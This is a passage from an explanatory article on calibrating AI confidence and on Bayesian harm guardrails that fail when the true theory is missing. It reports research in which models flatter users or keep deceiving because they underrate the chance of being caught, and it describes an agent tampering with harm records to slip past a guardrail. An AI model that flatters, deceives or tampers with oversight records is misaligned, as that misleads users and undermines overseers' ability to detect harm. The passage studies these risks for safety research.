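Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on a wide range of confidence levels first. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the share of right answers and that answer's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, and the average target is still 60%. They then choose training examples so that every target value appears equally often. Adding this stage reduced calibration error and improved the separation of right from wrong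 answers with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

What a model learns this way may apply only close to its training data. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on factual questions before answering. The predictions tracked accuracy on questions like those in training, but on other subjects they tracked consistency, meaning how strongly the model favored one answer over the rest. A model that reliably gives the same wrong answer would then report high confidence in it. When Meyer and colleagues drew three more answers to every question, all three repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight.

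Single answers may also be the wrong thing to train agents on. *The Confidence Dichotomy* proposes training tool-using agents on accuracy and calibration together. But *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that the calibration training it reviews scores one output at a time and never targets an agent's eventual success on a long task.

### Rescaling the reported number

An engineer who cannot retrain a model can still correct its stated confidence with temperature scaling, which adjusts forecasts after the model has made them. For a claim that is either right or wrong, temperature scaling multiplies the reported log odds by a constant.

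Suppose that a model's "95%" claims are right 80% of the time. The natural log odds are 2.94 for 95% (19 to 1) and 1.39 for 80% (4 to 1), so multiplying the model's log odds by 1.39/2.94, or 0.47, corrects these claims. The same factor turns a stated 99% into 90% and leaves 50% unchanged.

Tempering from even prior odds at η = 0.47 would give the same numbers, as in the example at the start. With any other prior, the two procedures give different results. Suppose a reasoner starts at 90% and weak evidence raises this to 95%. Tempering the evidence at η = 0.47 gives 93%. Rescaling the final 95% gives 80%, below the starting 90% even though the evidence was favorable.

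A positive factor also cannot move a report from one side of 50% to the other. If an agent reports 77% and succeeds 22% of the time, temperature scaling can bring the report down to 50% at best. *Platt scaling* avoids this by adding a constant:

new log odds = w × old log odds + b

Platt scaling corrects a model's stated confidence by multiplying its log-odds by w and adding b. An engineer fits w and b to cases with known outcomes. With w = 1 and b = −2.47, a report of 77% becomes 22%. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared Platt scaling with temperature scaling and two more flexible methods. Platt scaling consistently worked best for their task, correcting the confidence that readers infer from phrases such as "probably".

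### When the new cases differ

Both methods assume that reported and actual confidence will be related in the same way on new cases as on old ones. The next table applies the factor of 0.47, which always turns 95% into 80%, to new sets of "95%" claims.

| Share of "95%" claims that are right | Error before rescaling (points) | Error after rescaling (points) | Correct factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (as before) | 15 | 0 | 0.47 |
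| 60% | 35 | 20 | 0.14 |
| 97% | 2 | 17 | 1.18 |

The old factor is too weak but still helps if the new claims are right only 60% of the time, and it does harm if they are right 97% of the time. An old correction is therefore likely to help when the model errs in the same direction on both sets of cases, and by at least as much on the new set.

Yeh and colleagues' results fit this account. They fitted Platt scaling on one of three question sets and applied it to the other two. Averaged across five models, calibration error fell in every combination, by 12% to 62%. A correction fitted on MMLU, a set of exam questions, cut the error by 38% on MMLU but by only 12% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. A correction fitted on TruthfulQA cut the error there by 40%. Sometimes a correction fitted on a different question set worked better than one fitted on the set being tested. Yeh and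 colleagues say that this requires miscalibration in the same direction on both sets.

That condition can fail even for a single model. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on ConfidenceBench but overconfident on *Humanity's Last Exam*. A factor fitted on ConfidenceBench would be above 1, so applying it to *Humanity's Last Exam* would raise stated confidence that was already too high.

In *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, Bahi (2026) worked out exactly how a shift changes the correction factor in a simple case. A graph neural network classifies items partly by their links to other items, as when it infers a paper's subject from the papers it cites. If the network reports log odds of t, the log odds that it is right are κt, for some constant κ. The network is overconfident when κ is below 1, and multiplying the reported log odds by κ corrects them.

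The constant κ depends on how often links join items of the same class. With two classes and a network that averages the features of each item's neighbors, the averaging keeps 80% of the difference between the classes if 90% of links join items of the same class, but only 40% if 70% do. A network calibrated on the 90% items still computes its confidence on the 70% items as if the features were as informative as before. If each class is one standard deviation of the noise from the midpoint between them, and items have as many links as before, Bahi's formulas give a κ of about 0.37. Predictions made with 95% confidence are then right about 75% of the time.

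On all five real datasets tested, a single factor restored calibration as long as Bahi fitted it to the correct labels for the new items. Without those labels, Bahi estimated accuracy from how predictions changed when the data changed slightly. This halved the calibration gap in simulations but was unreliable on the real data. A single factor was therefore an adequate correction, but Bahi lacked a reliable way to tell how often the network was right on the new items. Bahi's theory covers a simple kind of network, so it applies to language models only by analogy.

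### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a guarantee that does not depend on the model being true or its probabilities being calibrated. It returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. For multiple-choice questions and a target of 90%, one version works like this:

1. Take 99 questions with known answers that played no part in training the model.
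2. Score each by one minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
3. Sort the scores and find the 90th smallest, for example 0.85.
4. For a new question, keep every option whose score is at most 0.85, which means every option with a probability of at least 15%.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its score for the right option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The probability is therefore at least 90% that this score is among the lowest 90 and the set contains the right option. If the model's probabilities are poor, the sets are larger but the guarantee still holds.

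The argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the old and new cases carries no information. The guarantee is also *marginal*, as Bahi notes of a version for graph neural networks, so it holds on average over all cases and not for each kind of case. Suppose three-quarters of the questions are easy and their sets contain the right answer 98% of the time, while the hard questions' sets contain it only 66% of the time. Overall coverage is then the guaranteed 90%. If only hard questions arrive after that, exchangeability fails and coverage drops to 66%.

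## Safety arguments that rely on an AI's posterior

Some AI safety proposals would have a Bayesian system estimate the chance of harm before another AI may act. The best-developed proposal includes a proof that this estimate is unlikely ever to be too low, but the proof requires the true theory to have nonzero prior probability. If the true theory has zero prior probability, the estimated chance of harm can fall toward zero even for dangerous actions, and a learning rate η below 1 only slows the fall. Worst-case reasoning can help, but it reduces usefulness.

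### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a *guardrail* that rejects any action whose estimated probability of harm is too high. The guardrail uses a posterior over a list of theories about the world, each of which gives its own probability that a proposed action will cause harm.

The posterior predictive averages these probabilities, and the average can be too low if the true theory has little weight. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If all the members are equally credible, the highest harm estimate is never below the true one. But some theories are far less credible than others, and a guardrail that used the highest estimate from all of them would block almost everything. It should therefore use the highest estimate from the well-supported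 theories only, which is safe if the true theory is always one of them.

The proof that it usually is goes as follows:

1. Let w be the posterior probability of the true theory. When an outcome x occurs, Bayes' rule multiplies w by p(x)/m(x), where p(x) is the probability that the true theory gave x and m(x) is the posterior predictive's. So 1/w is multiplied by m(x)/p(x).
2. Outcomes occur with probability p(x), so the average of m(x)/p(x) is the sum of m(x) over the possible outcomes, which is at most 1. On average, therefore, 1/w never rises.
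3. A positive quantity that never rises on average has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. In the same way, a gambler at a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying their money by 20.
4. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, w never falls below δ times the true theory's prior.

The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction c of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. If c is below δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in this set with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if the true theory has a prior of 10% and δ is 5%, its posterior has at least a 95% chance of staying above 0.5% forever, so any c below 0.5% is small enough. As long as the true theory is in the set, the highest harm estimate among the kept theories is at least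 as high as the true probability of harm.

The observations do not have to be independent, and the mix of cases can change over time. The argument also holds under tempering with η below 1, because a rival theory's likelihood ratio against the truth still averages at most 1 when raised to the power η.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions up to 25 times per episode. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. The overseer gave equal prior probability to 1,024 possible reward rules. A 95% guarantee would require c to be below about 0.00005, but the guardrail rejected almost every action when c was close to zero. When c was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like the simple posterior average.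 The true rule was always among the 1,024, so the experiment did not test what happens when it is missing.

### When the true theory is missing

If the true theory has a prior of zero, the guaranteed minimum, δ times the prior, is also zero. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their proof needs a positive prior. One of their counterexamples is a fair coin with two equally wrong hypotheses. The posterior swings between the two endlessly, and tempering only delays the swings. Demski and Garrabrant similarly point out that the existing proofs that AIXI acts well require realizability.

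Suppose an overseer has two theories about an AI agent, one in which 1% of its actions are harmful and one in which 20% are, and initially considers them equally likely. The true rate is 5%, and harms occur at exactly that rate. Human review starts whenever the predicted rate is above 3%.

| Actions | Harms | Predicted rate, η = 1 | Predicted rate, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
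| 40 | 2 | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 10 | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| 400 | 20 | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The 1% theory is the closest to the truth, and each action favors it by about 0.053 in log odds on average. After 200 actions, the ordinary posterior favors it by about 37,000 to 1 and predicts a rate of 1.0%, which is too low to trigger review. With η = 0.1, the odds are only 2.9 to 1 and the prediction is 5.9%, which does trigger review. The 5.9% is close to the true rate by luck, because the prediction is falling from 10.5% to 1.0% as actions accumulate. Review stops after about 41 actions with ordinary Bayes and about 407 with η = 0.1.

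Taking the highest estimate among well-supported theories does not solve the problem. With c = 0.02, the 20% theory drops out after about 74 actions (about 740 with η = 0.1), which leaves 1% as the highest estimate.

Adding the right theory solves the problem. If a 5% theory has a prior of 1% and the other two share the rest, ordinary Bayes gives it a posterior of nearly 99% after 200 actions and predicts a rate of just under 5%. No value of η can do this for a theory not on the list, since its prior is zero.

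Tempering can still keep the closest theory in the set. If η is below the critical value described by Grünwald and van Ommen, about 0.18 here, the argument that the true theory stays in the set applies to the closest one instead. But in this example the closest theory is the one that gives a probability of 1%.

Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior does better because it caps the total weight of the evidence. A cap of 40 actions would hold the prediction at 3.1%, so review would continue indefinitely. If the true rate were 3.5%, however, the prediction would settle at 1.3% under the same cap, and review would stop even though that true rate is above the threshold.

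### What counts as harm

An overseer can also be wrong about what harm is. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in that one predicts whether harm occurred and the other whether someone recorded it. As long as the records are accurate, no data can separate the two, so both can remain in the well-supported set. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail may be able to block an agent's first attempt. Once an agent has tampered with the records, the data start to favor the other theory, which does not count unrecorded damage as harm.

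A later proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), lets people describe harm in ordinary language and has the posterior cover several interpretations of their words. Its guardrail withholds a prediction if making it would raise the log odds of harm, compared with withholding it, by more than a set amount. Going from a 1% chance of harm to 2%, for example, raises the log odds by about 0.7. If the posterior leaves out the interpretation that people intended, the system faces the same problem as the overseer without a 5% theory.

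Work on such systems is under way. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers to build an alternative to today's leading AI models. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how such a predictor might assess an agent's plan to install a software patch. It adds independent verification and operational controls so that safety would not depend on the posterior alone.

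The bound also assumes that the system can compute its posterior. Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate it with a neural network. They list the network's errors as an open problem, including the risk that an agent might learn to exploit them. Using a language model's stated confidence as the probabilities would not avoid such errors, since that confidence can be far too high on difficult tasks.

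### Sets of distributions and the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to reason well when the truth is not among the hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy, one of its developers, explained in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that it borrows from imprecise probability, a theory used mainly by decision theorists and economists. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action whose worst expected result across the set is best. The agent can still have a prior over several such sets and learn which fit the world.

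In the review example, one hypothesis could be that each action has between a 1% and a 20% chance of causing harm. This hypothesis includes the true rate of 5%, which neither of the original theories does. Its worst case is 20%, so the overseer keeps reviewing actions no matter how much data arrives. To relax review safely, the overseer would need narrower hypotheses, such as "never more than 2%", and evidence that they hold.

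Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, illustrates the approach with a bet. An opponent chooses one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A player who bets on the answer wins $1.10 if right and loses $1 if wrong. A Bayesian who assumes that the choice of question is unrelated to the answers expects to gain 5 cents. But the opponent can predict both the answers and the bets, and always picks a question that the player will get wrong if there is one. The player then wins only when right about both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, and loses 47.5 cents per bet on average. An infra-Bayesian player considers every way the opponent might choose, finds that any bet loses money on average in the worst case, and refuses to play.

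Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a choice between two slot machines. One paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a "risky" world, the better machine sometimes deducted 1,000 points from the player. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent assigned no such probability and prepared for the worse case. *Regret* is how far an agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible.

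| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided most catastrophes without information about how common risky worlds were. When most worlds were safe, its caution led to a regret of 39.6, as much as an agent would accumulate by choosing the worse machine 99 times. The experiment also tested a bad prior rather than a missing hypothesis, since even the overconfident Bayesian agent assigned the risky world a probability of 1%.

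A common objection to infra-Bayesianism is that it makes agents too cautious. Its defenders reply that the agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open, and that it can learn hypotheses that limit how bad outcomes can be. But this works only if those hypotheses are both true and narrow enough to be useful. If the overseer's only hypotheses were that the rate is "at most 2%" and "at least 10%", neither would be true when the actual rate is 5%.

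The theory also has few strong results so far. *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism* gives the example of predicting a sequence of zeros and ones in which every fourth digit is zero. A predictor with good guarantees on each of its hypotheses could still get every digit wrong if none of them describes the full sequence. An infra-Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses include the rule "every fourth digit is zero" is guaranteed to get at least a quarter of the digits right. This is an improvement, but flipping a coin would get about half of them right.

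*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the current guarantees "pretty weak", though it considers the theory a plausible step forward. It adds that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of *traps*, which are actions that cause irreversible damage. This gap matters for safety because the worst harms are likely to be irreversible. In practice, Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only small sets of hypotheses, and only problems in which one choice does not affect the next. Even then, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

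### Misbehavior that the evidence seems to support

The false theories discussed so far were an overseer's. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI's own false beliefs can also keep it misbehaving, because its actions determine what evidence it sees. The paper's main example is *sycophancy*, agreeing with users who are wrong.

The AI in this setup can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them, and its objective is the user's approval. Its model of human preferences has a single parameter θ, with users approving of agreement with probability θ and of correction with probability 1 − θ. The AI therefore cannot represent users who usually approve of both.

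Suppose users approve of 60% of agreeing answers and 80% of corrections. An AI with a correct model would learn to correct people. If an AI with the false model starts by always agreeing, it will see 60% approval, conclude that θ is 0.6, and infer that users would approve of only 40% of corrections, so it will keep agreeing. If it starts by always correcting, it will see 80% approval, conclude that θ is 0.2, and keep correcting.

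For an AI that does some of each, the closest value of θ is

θ\* = s × 0.6 + (1 − s) × (1 − 0.8)

where s is the share of answers in which it agrees. This is above one half when s is above 75%, so an AI that starts out agreeing more often than that will drift toward always agreeing. If users approve of both kinds of answer less than half the time, the AI instead keeps switching, because whatever it is doing looks worse than the alternative. Within this model, only corrections are stable if users approve of corrections more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. Making corrections merely the more popular choice is not enough.

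Changing η would not end the AI's habit. The value of η affects how fast the posterior concentrates around θ\*, but θ\* itself depends only on the approval rates and the AI's actions.

Xu and colleagues apply the same mathematics to invented facts, using an AI that cannot tell fluent answers from accurate ones. They also consider an AI that decides whether to deceive. Successful deception earns 100 points, honesty earns 10, and getting caught loses 100, so deception pays off only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. If all the AI's theories put that chance at 10% or less, it will keep deceiving however often it is caught, which is another case of the missing-theory problem.

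Experiments on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested these predictions. In the sycophancy test, each model chose between agreeing with and correcting the user 50 times in a row, with its last ten choices and their scores in the prompt. The models reliably corrected users only where the theory predicted they would, and switched most often where it predicted cycles. In the deception test, a prompt gave each model an optimistic, mixed or pessimistic view of the risk. Models given the optimistic view deceived almost every time, even as the chance of getting caught approached 100%, while those given the pessimistic view almost never deceived, even when that chance was zero.

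The deception test is weak evidence about how misbehavior arises in practice. The beliefs came from the prompt, so the models may have been following instructions. The sycophancy test is more informative because its prompt did not say which action users preferred, but the models were playing for an explicit score in an artificial game.

Xu and colleagues recommend designing AI systems that cannot form the beliefs that would justify misbehavior, for example by preventing a risk estimate from ever falling below a fixed level. Such a system is deliberately misspecified to err on the side of safety. It could never learn that a risk was low, which is also a drawback of the infra-Bayesian agent's caution. The approach also requires designers to know in advance which beliefs are dangerous.

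Critics also object to safety guarantees that check an AI's behavior against a model of the world. If the model is false, a plan can pass the check and still be catastrophic. The same criticism applies to a harm guardrail whose theories were learned from human approval. If reviewers tend to approve of confident, agreeable answers, and approval counts as a sign of safety under every theory the guardrail uses, it may rate flattering but harmful advice as safe.

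### Checks on an overseer

A posterior only compares the theories on its list with one another, so it can't show that all of them are bad. In the review example, the ordinary posterior puts 99.997% probability on the 1% theory after ten harms in 200 actions. But ten or more harms would occur in only about one in 25,000 runs if that theory were true, and ten or fewer would occur in about one in 900 million if the 20% theory were true. An operator who computes both figures learns that neither theory is believable, without choosing an η.

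The operator can also compare the number of harms directly with the 3% threshold. Ten harms in 200 actions are not conclusive, since a true rate of 3% would produce at least that many about 8% of the time. But 100 harms in 2,000 actions are more than five standard deviations above the 60 expected at a 3% rate. So although the additional data made even the tempered overseer wrongly confident, they also let the operator detect its error.

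This check depends on accurate records of what happened after each action, which the agent must not be able to alter. The records should include actual harm, since harmful actions can still win approval, and cover some actions the agent would rarely choose. In the sycophancy example, the false model implies that the approval rates for agreeing and correcting add up to 100%. They add up to 140%, but an operator can discover this only by trying both.

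Records are much less useful for estimating the risk of rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that an action causes harm less than once in a million times, an operator would need about three million harm-free trials. For such harms, the overseer has to base its estimate mostly on its theories, which makes a missing theory more dangerous.

An overseer can also be accurate on average but predict poorly on a dangerous group of cases, just as conformal prediction can meet its overall coverage guarantee but have poor coverage on hard questions. Operators can look for such groups before deployment by withholding whole categories of cases from the overseer and comparing its predictions with the outcomes in those categories.

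If an overseer fails these tests, a low harm estimate from it does not justify letting an action proceed. Refusing every action can also be unsafe, for instance if the agent controls a power grid. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* therefore calls for a cautious default action and a separate analysis of the threshold in settings where doing nothing carries its own risk.
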